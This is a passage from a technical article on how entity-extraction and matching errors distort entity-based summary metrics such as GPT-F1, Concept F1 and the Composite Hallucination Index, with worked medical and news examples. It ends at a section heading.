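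Invented entities seem to be rare in these newer tests, but older models could be much worse. *Clinical Information Extraction From Notes of Veterans With Lymphoid Malignancies* reports that FLAN-T5, a Google model from 2022, produced snippets of text that weren't in the patients' notes and found only 263 of 1,347 mentions of a diagnosis.

Very small models can also fail to finish listing the entities in a long text. In Chaganti's study, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters gave unusable output for 27% of the news articles for this reason. Allowing it a longer answer barely helped, but the 4-billion-parameter version always finished.

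### Biomedical text

Models usually score lower on biomedical text. In tests by Zhang and Liu, GPT-3.5 scored 70.6 on CoNLL2003 but 47.7 on GENIA. Fine-tuning helps a great deal but doesn't remove the gap. In Zhan and colleagues' study, the best model on GENIA scored 79.73, four points below BERT-MRC, while the best model on CoNLL2003 beat BERT-MRC.

Language models have particular trouble with entity boundaries. Lv and colleagues found that four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters all scored low without fine-tuning. The best, GLM4-9B, reached 76.2 after fine-tuning on CMeEE-V2, a Chinese medical dataset. In 65.2% of its remaining errors, the answer only partly overlapped the correct entity, and sometimes the type was wrong too. About half of the boundary errors were off by at most two tokens (words or parts of words).

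In GENIA, the annotators marked the whole phrase "IL-5 promoter/enhancer-luciferase gene construct" as DNA and also marked two proteins inside it, IL-5 and luciferase. A model that leaves off the last word gets no credit for the whole phrase, even though its answer is almost correct.

Prompted models make boundary errors too. These made up most of the errors by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in *Leveraging large language models for rare disease named entity recognition* (Xi, Deng and Wang, 2026). GPT-4o also confused signs, which a doctor can observe or measure, with symptoms, which only the patient can report.

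Many of these datasets consist of research abstracts, and the rare-disease texts come from a reference database. None of them closely resembles a doctor-patient chat, where people describe symptoms in everyday words and correct themselves, so the error rates measured on them may not apply to conversations like those that Nair and colleagues summarized.

### No single right list

Some of these errors are disagreements about what counts as an entity. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, tested this on three sets of biomedical abstracts. They first gave the models a short prompt naming the entity types, then added the guidelines the human annotators had used. Each cell shows F1 without and then with the guidelines.

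| Dataset | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 46 → 73 | 40 → 63 | 31 → 55 |
| BC5CDR | 80 → 85 | 68 → 76 | 58 → 64 |
| BioRED | 74 → 76 | 61 → 67 | 45 → 53 |

With the guidelines, every model improved on every dataset, and the gains on NCBI Disease were very large. The guidelines gave GPT-5 the dataset's labeling rules, not new medical knowledge. General terms such as "disease" and "syndrome" don't count as entities, but "cancer" and "tumor" do. "Tumorigenesis" doesn't count because it is a biological process. An expression that names several diseases at once, such as "breast and ovarian cancer", is a single entity, and the full name of a disease and its abbreviation are separate ones. These rules are sensible, but a doctor who hadn't read them would also get many of the answers wrong.

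The guidelines also changed how many entities Gemini marked. The published figures imply that it marked about 1,000 in the NCBI abstracts without the guidelines and about 650 with them, while the annotators marked 791.

Some of the improvement on NCBI Disease would not help an entity score. The dataset divides diseases into four types, one of which is for disease names that modify another noun. A model could easily find the right words and choose the wrong type. BC5CDR has only two types, chemicals and diseases, and GPT-5 gained just five points there.

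Better guidelines can also create new errors. Kim and colleagues had the models revise the guidelines after comparing their answers with the annotators' on ten abstracts. GPT-5 had missed "microcephaly", "mental retardation" and "short stature" in a description of a family, so it added a rule for lists of clinical findings. It then found all three, but in a description of Wilson disease it also started marking "copper accumulation", which the annotators hadn't marked. Overall, the revisions typically added one to three points.

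Human annotators don't agree perfectly, even with guidelines. Agreement was about 87.5% for diseases in both NCBI Disease and BC5CDR, compared with 96% for chemicals in BC5CDR. It was 83.5% in the rare-disease texts that Xi and colleagues used. We shouldn't expect an extractor to do much better. Its score also depends partly on how clearly the entity type is defined. For example, GPT-3.5 scored 91.2 for people in CoNLL2003 but only 21.2 for "miscellaneous".

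Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in an earlier study, *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models*, by reading answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In most tests, missed phrases and phrases that the annotators hadn't marked made up more than 60% of the errors. The models extracted so many unmarked phrases that the researchers questioned the quality of the human labels. The models also tended to include extra words, such as adjectives, times and places, so the researchers proposed accepting near matches.

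GPT-F1's extraction prompt relies on worked examples instead of detailed guidelines. The results on legal text suggest that well-chosen examples can help a lot, but they have to cover the doubtful cases.

### Which errors affect an entity score

Language models are bad at counting characters, but this doesn't affect GPT-F1, which compares lists of entities without their positions. A team that needs positions can use a program to search the text for each entity. The search will also catch many invented entities, but it will reject harmless rewordings, such as "slow" where the text says "not fast at all".

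Type errors usually don't matter, because a name still matches if the extractor lists it as a location in one text and as an organization in another, as it might with Inter. They can matter when a prompt asks for only one type. Xi and colleagues asked GPT-4o for signs and symptoms separately, so a sign that the model mistakes for a symptom is an extra item on the symptom list and may be missing from the list of signs. If type errors are excluded, about 41% of LLaMA's errors on CoNLL2003 are phrases that the annotators hadn't marked, 37% are boundary errors and 22% are missed entities.

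The effect of a boundary error depends on the matcher and on which words the extractor adds or drops. A lenient matcher should accept "defender Joceyln Angloma" for "Joceyln Angloma". But if the extractor shortens "short stature" to "stature", the medical finding is lost, and the matcher should reject the shortened entity.

Missed and extra entities matter most because they change the list, and therefore precision or recall. Granularity, meaning how finely the extractor divides the text, can also change these scores without any real mistake. For example, an extractor could correctly list "breast and ovarian cancer" as one entity or as two. Skura and colleagues count "Article 38, paragraph 5, of the Rules of Court" as two entities, the provision and the rules, but a case citation of more than 30 tokens as one.

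Repeated entities are a similar problem. *A Guideline-Augmented Multi-Agent Framework for Schema-as-Code Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions duplicates as a common fault when models write their answers freely. Annotators for NCBI Disease are supposed to mark every repetition, but a summary score should normally count each entity only once. Unless a program removes the duplicates, a symptom mentioned three times in the summary could count three times.

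An entity score may depend more on the extractor's consistency than on its agreement with any particular set of guidelines. If the extractor lists "copper accumulation" for both the summary and the reference, the two match, but if it lists the phrase for only one of them, the score can fall even though the texts agree.

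## How extraction and matching errors change the score

Errors in extraction or matching change precision and recall, sometimes enough to rank the worse of two systems first. If we know how often each kind of error happens, we can calculate the size of the change with simple arithmetic.

### Four matching rules

The simplest rule counts two entities as a match only if they are the same string. *Context Entities Recall* seems to work this way. It is a metric in Ragas, a software library for evaluating systems that retrieve passages from documents before they answer a question. The metric scores the retrieved passages, not a summary, but it uses a language model to extract the entities and calculates entity recall in the same way. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the metric with the same formula.

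In Ragas' example, a reference describing the Taj Mahal has six listed entities: Taj Mahal, Yamuna, Agra, 1631, Shah Jahan and Mumtaz Mahal. One retrieved passage mentions four of them, so its recall is 4/6, or 0.67. Another mentions only the Taj Mahal, so its recall is 1/6, or 0.17.

The reference text also calls Agra an Indian city, but the extractor left "India" out of the reference list and included it in the lists for both passages. If it had turned "Indian" into "India" in the reference list, the two scores would have been 5/7 (0.71) and 2/7 (0.29). Neither version of the list is wrong. Ragas' *Metrics* page describes the extraction prompt as a setting that users can change, so two teams could report the same metric but count different entities.

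The documentation doesn't describe any handling of synonyms. The extractor shortened "the river Yamuna" in the reference text to "Yamuna". If it had kept "river Yamuna" in one list and shortened it in the other, a string comparison would have found no match. Ignoring capital letters and punctuation helps with small differences in spelling, but this kind of cleaning won't match "hematuria" with "blood in the urine".

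Comparing codes from a shared vocabulary such as UMLS, as Concept F1 does, can match those two. This fails when the vocabulary makes finer distinctions than the comparison requires. "Abdominal pain" and "lower abdominal pain" have separate codes, so a strict comparison rejects them. Vocabularies also differ in their level of detail. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, linked MeSH, which librarians use to index medical papers, to SNOMED CT, which hospitals use in patient records. Many terms had no single counterpart because SNOMED CT is more detailed.

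Some descriptions have no code in the vocabulary. In a chat that Chintagunta and colleagues published, a doctor asks about pus and the patient answers, "If the bubbles pop it leaks out a watery substance". A vocabulary lookup should find pus, but it will probably find nothing for the bubbles, so a summary that leaves them out won't lose points.

Embedding similarity doesn't need a vocabulary. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a phrase's meaning, and the matcher accepts two entities if their embeddings are similar enough. But "type 1 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes" occur in very similar contexts, so they tend to have similar embeddings. In *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, Mehta, Ojo and Curry (2026) tested metrics on synthetic examples of eight kinds of change, including synonyms, reordering, negation and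 altered numbers. Embedding-based metrics such as BERTScore did best overall but failed badly on altered numbers and reversed negations.

Matching also depends on the similarity threshold, which can reject real synonyms if it is too high or accept different diseases as matches if it is too low. If "type 1 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes" score as more similar than "hematuria" and "blood in the urine", no threshold can match the synonyms and still separate the two diseases.

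GPT-F1 uses a language model as its matcher because such a model can take meaning and context into account, but it can also wrongly match entities with similar names. Ravideshik and Kejriwal give the example of two database records called "The Fast and the Furious", both with the same director. One is the 2001 film and the other is the whole series. When they asked a language model whether the records matched, it answered yes with a confidence of 8 out of 10. An exact string comparison would have made the same mistake, but separate codes for the film and the series would have prevented it.

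### Asking a model to check the matches

A team that doesn't trust its matcher might ask another language model to review the decisions. Ravideshik and Kejriwal tested this kind of review on entity alignment, the task of deciding whether records in two databases refer to the same thing. The records list properties and relationships, so the models had much more information than a phrase from a summary would give them.

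The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, both from 2024, and the more recent Claude Opus 4.7. Each judge saw a pair of records and an alignment program's decision, "match" or "non-match", and rated from 0 to 10 how well the evidence justified that decision. The researchers calculated the probability that a correct decision would get a higher rating than an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for a judge that guesses.

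With the decision visible, results ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, and on two of the three datasets none was above 0.53. Telling the judges to reason step by step from the evidence alone didn't solve the problem. When the researchers hid the decision and asked the models to predict the answer, the probability that a matching pair scored higher than a non-matching one was 0.93 to 0.95 on the medical records. For one alignment program's output on records with distinctive names, it was 0.98 to 1.00.

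Ravideshik and Kejriwal call the problem *anchor bias*, a tendency to rationalize the displayed decision instead of assessing the evidence. To test it more directly, they reversed the displayed decision and left everything else the same. In 53% to 99% of pairs, the rating moved by more than two points. However, they acknowledge that a good judge should also change its rating when a correct decision becomes an incorrect one, and that the ratings didn't consistently move toward the displayed decision. They also note that hiding the decision changes the task from grading to predicting, so removing the label may not explain all of the improvement.

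Their film example doesn't fit the explanation very well either. The alignment program had correctly answered "non-match", but the judge disagreed and rated that decision 3 out of 10, apparently because the names were the same. Names clearly mattered in the medical records. When the researchers replaced them with anonymous labels, ratings fell by more than two points for 61% to 69% of pairs in six of the nine combinations of judge and prompt.

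The high scores with the decision hidden may not carry over to summaries, because the non-matching pairs in that test were mostly random, and random records are easy to tell apart. A matcher for medical summaries must handle near misses such as "abdominal pain" and "lower abdominal pain".

GPT-F1's matcher is not given any earlier decision, so it can't have anchor bias in this sense. A team that adds a second model as a check can avoid this bias by having that model decide each match without the first model's decisions, then reviewing the disagreements.

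### When the extractor misses entities

Suppose a reference summary has 100 entities and the generated summary contains 90 of them. True recall, R, is 0.90. The extractor finds only 80% of the entities in the generated summary, and this share is its *sensitivity*, s. If the matcher compares two lists and makes no mistakes, and each entity is equally likely to be missed, the extractor finds 72 of the 90. Then:

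Observed recall = s × R = 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

This assumes that the reference list is complete, but random misses in the reference don't change the result on average. If the extractor finds 80 of the 100 reference entities, about 72 of those 80 will be in the generated summary. The extractor finds 80% of those 72, or 57.6, and 57.6/80 is again 0.72.

Observed precision is true precision multiplied by the extractor's sensitivity on the reference, because a generated entity can't match a reference entity that the extractor missed. A low precision score can therefore mean that the summary contains invented entities or that the extractor missed entities in the reference.

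All this assumes that misses in the two texts are independent, which is often unrealistic. An extractor that doesn't recognize the name of a new drug will probably miss it in both texts, and then the drug doesn't affect the score. Since it isn't in the list of reference entities, leaving it out of the summary doesn't count as an omission.

For example, suppose a reference has eight symptoms and two drugs, and the extractor finds only the symptoms. One generated summary includes all ten entities and another omits both drugs. Both summaries get a recall of 8/8, although the second summary's true recall is 8/10. If a third summary invented a drug that the extractor didn't recognize, its measured precision wouldn't fall.

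An extractor can look better than it is when it misses the same entities in both texts. If it misses drug names, for example, the score can stay high but no longer measures whether the summary is right about drugs. Comparing scores across summaries won't reveal the problem, because every summary benefits. Someone has to read the texts and look for entities that are in neither list.

### When the matcher makes mistakes

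A matcher can avoid some of these losses by looking for each reference entity in the full text of the generated summary, as GPT-F1's matcher can. It may still reject an entity that is there or accept one that isn't. Let t be the matcher's sensitivity, the share of entities present in the summary that it accepts. Let f be its false-accept rate, the share of absent entities that it accepts by mistake. (*Specificity* is 1 − f.) Then:

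Observed recall = tR + f(1 − R)

The table applies this to two summarization systems, with t = 0.95 and f = 0.20.

| | True recall | Present and accepted | Absent but accepted | Observed recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.90 | 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 | 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.020 | 0.875 |
| System B | 0.60 | 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.570 | 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.080 | 0.650 |

The better system loses a little and the worse system gains a little, so the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.225. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes the same relationship in a form that makes the reason clearer. In the notation used here, it is:

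Observed recall = f + (t − f)R

Each extra point of true recall raises the observed score by only t − f points, or 0.75 points in this example. The equation comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Solving it for R gives a corrected score when t and f are known.

A matcher like this one makes scores too high when true recall is below 0.80 and too low when it is above. A summary with none of the reference entities would get 0.20, and one with all of them would get 0.95. The matcher also narrows the gaps between summaries, which makes them harder to distinguish from chance. To detect a gap of 0.225 as reliably as one of 0.30, a team would need about 1.8 times as many entities.

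*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports measured values of t and f for a different matching task, in which GPT-5.4 decided whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. The model accepted 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 others, so t was 0.87 and f was 0.03. At these rates, true recalls of 0.90 and 0.60 would be measured as about 0.79 and 0.54.

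Those error rates are for single pairs. If a matcher compares each reference entity with every entity in the summary, any of those comparisons can produce a false match. If the chance of a false match is 3.2% per comparison and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.968¹⁰, or about 28%, with ten candidates and about 48% with twenty. In practice, the same few confusing pairs probably cause most of the mistakes, so the increase should be smaller. Still, there are more chances for a false match in a long summary, which could inflate its recall relative to a short summary's.

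### Why uneven errors do more harm

In the example with t = 0.95 and f = 0.20, the matcher was equally accurate on both systems, and the better system still came first. This is always the case when the error rates are equal and t is greater than f. If the rates differ, the order can change:

| | True recall | Extractor's sensitivity | Observed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
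| System B | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

System B includes more of the reference entities, but system A gets the higher score because the extractor is more sensitive on system A's summaries. A less sensitive extractor would rank the two correctly if its sensitivity were the same on both. At a sensitivity of 0.7, for example, system A would score 0.56 and system B 0.63, which are both too low but in the right order. If sensitivity is 0.9 on system A, the ranking reverses when sensitivity on system B is below 0.8.

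A difference like this could come from writing style. One system might copy phrases from the conversation and the other might reword them, or one might write lists and the other dense paragraphs. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested how well five models, including GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, check whether a source supports a claim, using 11 datasets. The models tended to reject true claims that were heavily reworded and to accept false claims that shared many words with the source. In the summarization datasets, they caught false claims with high word overlap only about half the time. Both errors would favor a system that copies a lot over one that rewords.

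In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) calculates the error in any comparison of two scores as the signed error in one minus the signed error in the other. In the reversed ranking, system A's score is 0.08 too low and system B's is 0.27 too low. The difference of 0.19 is larger than B's real lead of 0.10, so A is wrongly ranked first. If both scores had been 0.27 too low, the errors would have cancelled and the measured gap would have been correct.

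Crayton also tested how much a scorer's overall accuracy can obscure differences between kinds of prompt. The study used six kinds of prompt to ask six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer decided whether each answer made an unsupported claim. The scorer's F1 was 0.916 across all 288 answers, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% for one kind of prompt to 33.3% for another. Each kind had only 48 answers, and a statistical test couldn't rule out that the true rates were equal.

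A larger check on matched answers was more convincing. By the automatic scorer's measure, a prompt expressing certainty that the model knew the answer raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral prompt. When a second language model labelled the same answers, the increase was only 2.3 points and could have been zero. The second model's labels aren't ground truth either, but the disagreement between the two automatic raters was large enough to change the conclusion.

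The same judge can also be much better at grading one model's answers than another's, and the gap may vary by subject. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers to exam questions. For biology, t − f was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. If t and f stayed constant, a real improvement of 10 points would raise Qwen's score by about 4 points and Gemma's by about 1. For mathematics, the values were 0.52 and 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance.

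Machine translation has the same problem. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) compared the automatic metric XCOMET with human ratings of 15 Chinese-to-English systems. The human ratings deduct points for errors, so scores nearer zero are better. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human rating of −5.2 for the best system and −10.2 for the worst. The worst system was 15th by human rating but 12th by XCOMET score. XCOMET had the highest correlation with human ratings of any metric in that year's competition.

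These studies didn't test entity scores, and the harm isn't always so serious. When Godbole and Jia compared pairs of systems, GPT-4-turbo got 26% of the pairs wrong on average. It either found a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that they did show. None of the checkers reversed a significant difference. Uneven errors can still distort small gaps between systems, though large gaps are probably safe from most of them.

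Two checkers with the same overall accuracy can give very different scores. On one of Godbole and Jia's datasets, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and rejected 53% of unsupported ones. For Bespoke-7B, a smaller checker, these rates were nearly reversed. If the source supported 80% of a system's claims, GPT-4-turbo would accept about 64% of all the claims and Bespoke-7B about 49%. A team that changed checkers between two evaluations could mistake this difference for a real change in quality.

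### Splitting and merging entities

An extractor can also change the score by dividing a phrase differently in the two texts. Suppose both texts report the same symptoms, but the extractor lists "fever" and "nausea and vomiting" for the reference and "fever", "nausea" and "vomiting" for the generated summary. With exact string matching, only "fever" matches, so recall is 1/2, precision is 1/3 and F1 is 0.4. A language model used for matching would probably accept all the entities in both directions, giving a perfect score.

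*Learning to Extract Structured Entities Using Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving partial credit instead. Its metric, AESOP, pairs each entity in one list with at most one in the other, scores each pair by the words they share, and divides the total by the length of the longer list. On the names alone, "fever" scores 1, and "nausea and vomiting" paired with "nausea" scores 1/3 because they share one of their three distinct words. "Vomiting" is left unmatched. The final score is (1 + 1/3)/3, or 0.44, which is hardly better than with exact matching. The one-to-one rule prevents a system from getting credit twice for the same entity, but it also lowers the score when one list harmlessly splits an entity that the other keeps whole.

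A lenient matcher doesn't fully remove the problem, because splitting changes how much each part of the text counts. If a summary mentions the fever but leaves out the nausea and vomiting, its recall is 1/2 when the reference list has "nausea and vomiting" as one entity and 1/3 when it has them as two. If the summary leaves out only the vomiting, recall is 2/3 with the split list. With the merged list, it is 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the matcher accepts "nausea" for the whole phrase.

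Splitting entities can also reduce the penalty for an invented one. A summary with four correct entities and one invented one has a precision of 4/5, or 0.80. If the extractor splits two of the correct entities into two each, precision rises to 6/7, or 0.86, although the summary hasn't changed.

### Short lists

The formulas for missed and falsely accepted entities describe averages over many entities. A single summary may have only a few, and then one error changes its score a lot. For example, if the reference lists two entities, recall can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

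Suppose a summary contains every reference entity and the extractor finds each one independently with a probability of 0.8. With two entities, the summary gets a recall of 1 64% of the time, 0.5 32% of the time, and 0 4% of the time, so it has a 36% chance of scoring 0.5 or lower. With twenty entities, that chance is about 0.3%.

This is a particular problem for metrics that score each section separately, as GPT-F1 does, because a section may contain only one or two entities. Averaging over many patients reduces the random variation but not the bias from missed entities, so the average for perfect summaries would still settle at 0.8.

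### Empty lists

Recall is 0/0 when the reference has no entities, and the rule for scoring these cases can affect the average more than any difference between the systems. In a hypothetical set of ten summaries, four correctly contain no entities because their references have none, and the other six each have an F1 of 0.8. The average F1 is 0.48 if the empty cases count as 0, 0.88 if they count as 1, and 0.80 if the program leaves them out.

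Nair, Katariya and colleagues (2021) counted them as 0 in *Adding more data does not always help*, a study of PEGASUS on snippets of medical chats. They took the rule and the test set from Chintagunta and colleagues, who called the rule conservative. To find the highest possible score, they compared the reference summaries with themselves. Concept F1 was only 0.63, and the score for whether concepts were correctly affirmed or negated was 0.45. Their best model's concept F1 of 0.44 was therefore about 70% of the maximum, though it would look poor on a scale that ends at 1.

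The rule for empty lists may also explain most of a drop in scores between two earlier studies. The version of Dr. Summarize with a penalty on generating words had a Concept F1 of 72.8 in the original study by Joshi and colleagues, but only 39.95 when Chintagunta and colleagues trained and tested it on their own data. Dividing 39.95 by the maximum of 0.63 gives about 63, though this still isn't strictly comparable with 72.8 because the data differed.

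The zero rule also means that, when the reference has no entities, a summary that correctly mentions none gets the same score of 0 as one that invents five symptoms. The metric therefore can't penalize inventions in the cases where they may be easiest to identify.

Ragas probably gives empty lists a score of 0 as well. In its documentation, a passage that perfectly matches a reference about the Eiffel Tower and Paris scores 0.999999995 instead of 1. That is 2 divided by 2.00000001, so Ragas seems to add 0.00000001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With an empty reference list, the score would be 0 divided by 0.00000001, which is 0.

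### Pooling counts or averaging scores

Pooling the counts across a test set, as in Concept F1, gives every entity the same weight, while averaging the scores of single summaries gives every summary the same weight. The two methods can rank systems differently, even if the extractor and matcher make no mistakes. In this example, one patient's reference has 20 entities and another's has two:

| | Long reference | Short reference | Pooled recall | Average recall |
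|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 18/20 | 0/2 | 18/22 = 0.82 | 0.45 |
| System B | 14/20 | 2/2 | 16/22 = 0.73 | 0.85 |

System A scores higher with pooling, although its summary for one patient has none of the right entities. System B scores higher with averaging, but half of its score depends on two entities, so one extraction error among them could lower its average from 0.85 to 0.60.

Wu and colleagues describe a similar problem within one text. A paragraph mentions ten entities and 19 facts about them, ten of which concern the same entity. One system finds all ten facts about that entity and none about the others, while another finds one fact about each entity. Both have a pooled recall of 10/19. Averaging recall over the entities instead gives the first system 0.10 and the second 0.91.

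Scoring empty lists as zero only makes sense if the program averages scores over snippets. If it pools the counts instead, an empty list adds nothing and the maximum score is 1. The formulas that Chintagunta et al. and Nair, Katariya et al. published pool the counts, but their maximum of 0.63 suggests that the program averaged over snippets. In that case, about 37% of the snippets had empty lists.

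F1 can be averaged across summaries or calculated from average precision and recall, and the two methods can give different scores. If one summary has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and another has the reverse, each has an F1 of 0.67, so the average is also 0.67. But their average precision and recall are both 0.75, which gives an F1 of 0.75. When a paper reports only "average F1", the term could refer to either number.

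## What an entity score does not measure

Even with perfect extraction and matching, an entity score depends on which things a summary mentions, not on whether its statements about them are true or important.

### Four wrong summaries with perfect scores

Take this short source, which can also serve as the reference summary:

"Maria has kidney disease. Her doctor replaced her ibuprofen with paracetamol, 500 mg twice a day. She has no chest pain. Her sister Ana has diabetes."

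A metric that counts people's names, drugs, symptoms and diseases would find seven entities: Maria, kidney disease, ibuprofen, paracetamol, chest pain, Ana and diabetes. Each summary in the table copies the source but introduces one error.

| Error | What the summary has instead | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed relation | "Her doctor replaced her paracetamol with ibuprofen" | 7/7 | 7/7 |
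| Dropped negation | "She has chest pain" | 7/7 | 7/7 |
| Changed quantity | "paracetamol, 5,000 mg twice a day" | 7/7 | 7/7 |
| Wrong person | "Maria has diabetes" and "Ana has kidney disease" | 7/7 | 7/7 |

All four get an F1 of 1, the same as an exact copy of the source. Some of the errors are dangerous, because ibuprofen can make kidney disease worse and 10 grams of paracetamol a day can cause liver failure.

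A metric that also counted doses would list eight entities, and the wrong dose would lower the third summary's precision and recall to 7/8. The other three summaries would still get perfect scores. GPT-F1's section headings might reveal the dropped negation, but they wouldn't reveal the errors involving the drugs or the sisters.

### Scoring relations and quantities separately

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) score entities, relations and quantities separately. A relation is a subject, a verb and an object, such as "doctor, replaced, ibuprofen". Their Composite Hallucination Index (*CHI*) is the harmonic mean of the three scores. It uses spaCy, not a chat model, to find the entities.

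The quantity score accepts numbers within 5% of each other, to allow for rounding, so it should reject 5,000 mg in place of 500 mg. The relation score might detect the swapped drugs, but it accepts relations with similar enough embeddings, and these two differ by only one drug name. All three scores would probably not detect the dropped negation, because a relation contains only a subject, a verb and an object and doesn't record negation.

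The three scores were only weakly correlated, at 0.195 for entities and relations, −0.149 for entities and quantities, and −0.100 for relations and quantities. Katwe and colleagues conclude that the scores capture different kinds of error. That is plausible, but the weak correlations could also come from noisy measurement, as CHI's agreement with human ratings of single summaries was only 0.08. Either way, a good entity score from this system is a poor predictor of its relation or quantity scores.

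The paper also reports that 28% of errors in medical texts involved entities, 52% relations and 20% quantities. If these figures are right, an entity score would miss most of these errors. However, the researchers made one of the five sets of summaries by swapping numbers and reversing relations in the references. If the figures include that set, they overstate how often real systems make such errors.

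The entity part of CHI has a problem of its own. Let I, R and G be the sets of entities in the source (the input), the reference and the generated summary. The formula uses five quantities:

- Extractiveness: EF = 3|I ∩ R ∩ G| / (|I| + |R| + |G|)
- Positive hallucination: PH = 2|R ∩ G| / (|R| + |G|)
- Over-focus: OF = 2|I ∩ G| / (|I| + |G|)
- Negative hallucination: NH = the share of G that is in neither I nor R
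- Lost focus: LF = (|R| − |I ∩ R| + |I ∩ R ∩ G|) / (|R| + |G|)

The Entity Hallucination Index, in which higher is better, is then:

EHI = (e^PH + e^EF) / (e^PH + e^EF + e^NH + e^OF + e^LF)

If the summary is an exact copy of the source about Maria, all three sets contain the same seven entities. EF, PH and OF are each 1, NH is 0, and LF is 7/14, or 0.5. The index is therefore 5.44/10.80, or about 0.50, even though every entity is correct.

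The copy scores low partly because two of the formulas don't match their descriptions. Over-focus is supposed to penalize entities that the summary takes from the source but the reference omits, but its formula counts every entity that the summary shares with the source. Lost focus is supposed to penalize reference entities missing from the summary, but its formula also counts some that are present. Correcting both would raise the copy's score only to 0.64. That is the highest score the formula can give, because e^0 is 1 and each penalty therefore adds at least 1 to the denominator. The paper reports 0.92 for one example with correct entities, a score that can't have come from the published formula.

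### True statements that are not in the source

An entity score can also penalize a summary for adding correct information that isn't in the source. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, examined 800 BBC article summaries generated by BART, a summarizer that predates chat models. One article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", but BART's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added title and first name were correct and probably useful to readers.

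The annotators checked 2,838 entities, including dates and numbers, against the articles and then against sources such as Wikipedia. The articles supported 67.7% of them. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, and 14.8% were unsupported and not factual, so about half of the unsupported entities were true. That share may be slightly higher, because annotators labelled an entity as not factual if they found nothing online to prove or disprove it.

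Checking whether an entity appears in the article was 92.9% accurate at identifying unsupported entities, but only 81.3% accurate at separating true entities from false ones. Cao and colleagues raised the second figure to 91.0% with a classifier that also uses the probabilities a language model assigns to the entity with and without the article. An entity is more likely to be wrong if the article doesn't raise its probability.

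Whether a true addition is a fault depends on the purpose of the summary. Adding Juncker's title does no harm in a news summary. In a medical record, changing "diabetes" to "type 2 diabetes" would be a fault even if the guess were correct, because the next doctor would assume that someone had made that diagnosis.

The remaining 1.9% of entities (55) misrepresented the article, for example by attaching a number to the wrong event. A string comparison would accept most of these. They make up only 12% of the false entities, so invented entities were much more common here. But summarizers trained on this dataset learn to invent details because its references often contain details missing from the articles, so misused entities could be a larger share of the errors on other datasets.

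### Which entities matter

A plain count gives every entity the same weight. If a reference has ten entities, including a penicillin allergy and the town where the patient lives, a summary that omits either one has a recall of 9/10. Missed medication allergies were a typical problem in the 28% of MEDSUM-ENT's summaries that doctors judged potentially harmful.

A team could give more weight to important entities, but people would have to agree on which ones are important. In *GUMsley* (Lin and Zeldes, 2024), annotators decided which of a document's entities a given summary mentioned. Their agreement was a kappa of 0.978, where 1 is perfect, but they weren't judging importance themselves. When an earlier project asked crowdworkers to do that, agreement was only about 63%, even though nearly 20% of the labels had been discarded as untrustworthy.

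*GUM-SAGE* (Lin and Zeldes, 2025) measured the importance of entities by collecting five one-sentence summaries of each of 213 documents. On average, 13.8% of a document's entities appeared in at least one summary, 4.9% in at least three, and 2.1% in all five. These shares imply that one summary typically contains 52% to 62% of the entities in another summary of the same document. A recall of 0.55 against a single reference could therefore reflect a different choice of what to include rather than a worse one. However, language models wrote most of the summaries, and people might agree with each other more or less than the models did.

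Readers also don't want as many entities as possible. *From Sparse to Dense* (Adams, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a prompt called Chain of Density. GPT-4 wrote a short summary of a news article and rewrote it four times, adding one to three missing entities each time without making the summary longer. Four of the researchers then chose their favourite of the five versions for each of 100 articles. GPT-4 also rated the summaries from 1 to 5.

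| Version | Entities | Entities per token | First-choice votes | Informativeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 0.089 | 8.3% | 4.34 | 4.96 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 0.129 | 30.8% | 4.62 | 4.92 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 0.148 | 23.0% | 4.67 | 4.84 |
| 4 | 10.8 | 0.158 | 22.5% | 4.74 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 0.167 | 15.5% | 4.73 | 4.61 |

Adams and colleagues put the preferred density at about 0.15 entities per token, close to the 0.151 of human-written summaries. The third version, which was the median choice, has this density, although the second version got the most votes. Recall against the source would be highest for the fifth version, which has the most entities, but it got fewer first-choice votes than any version except the first. In the summary of one article about a cyberattack, the added names made a sentence so awkward that readers preferred the previous version.

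Agreement among the voters was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.112), so the study is stronger evidence that readers dislike very low and very high densities than that 0.15 is the right density.

### Training or choosing a system by its score

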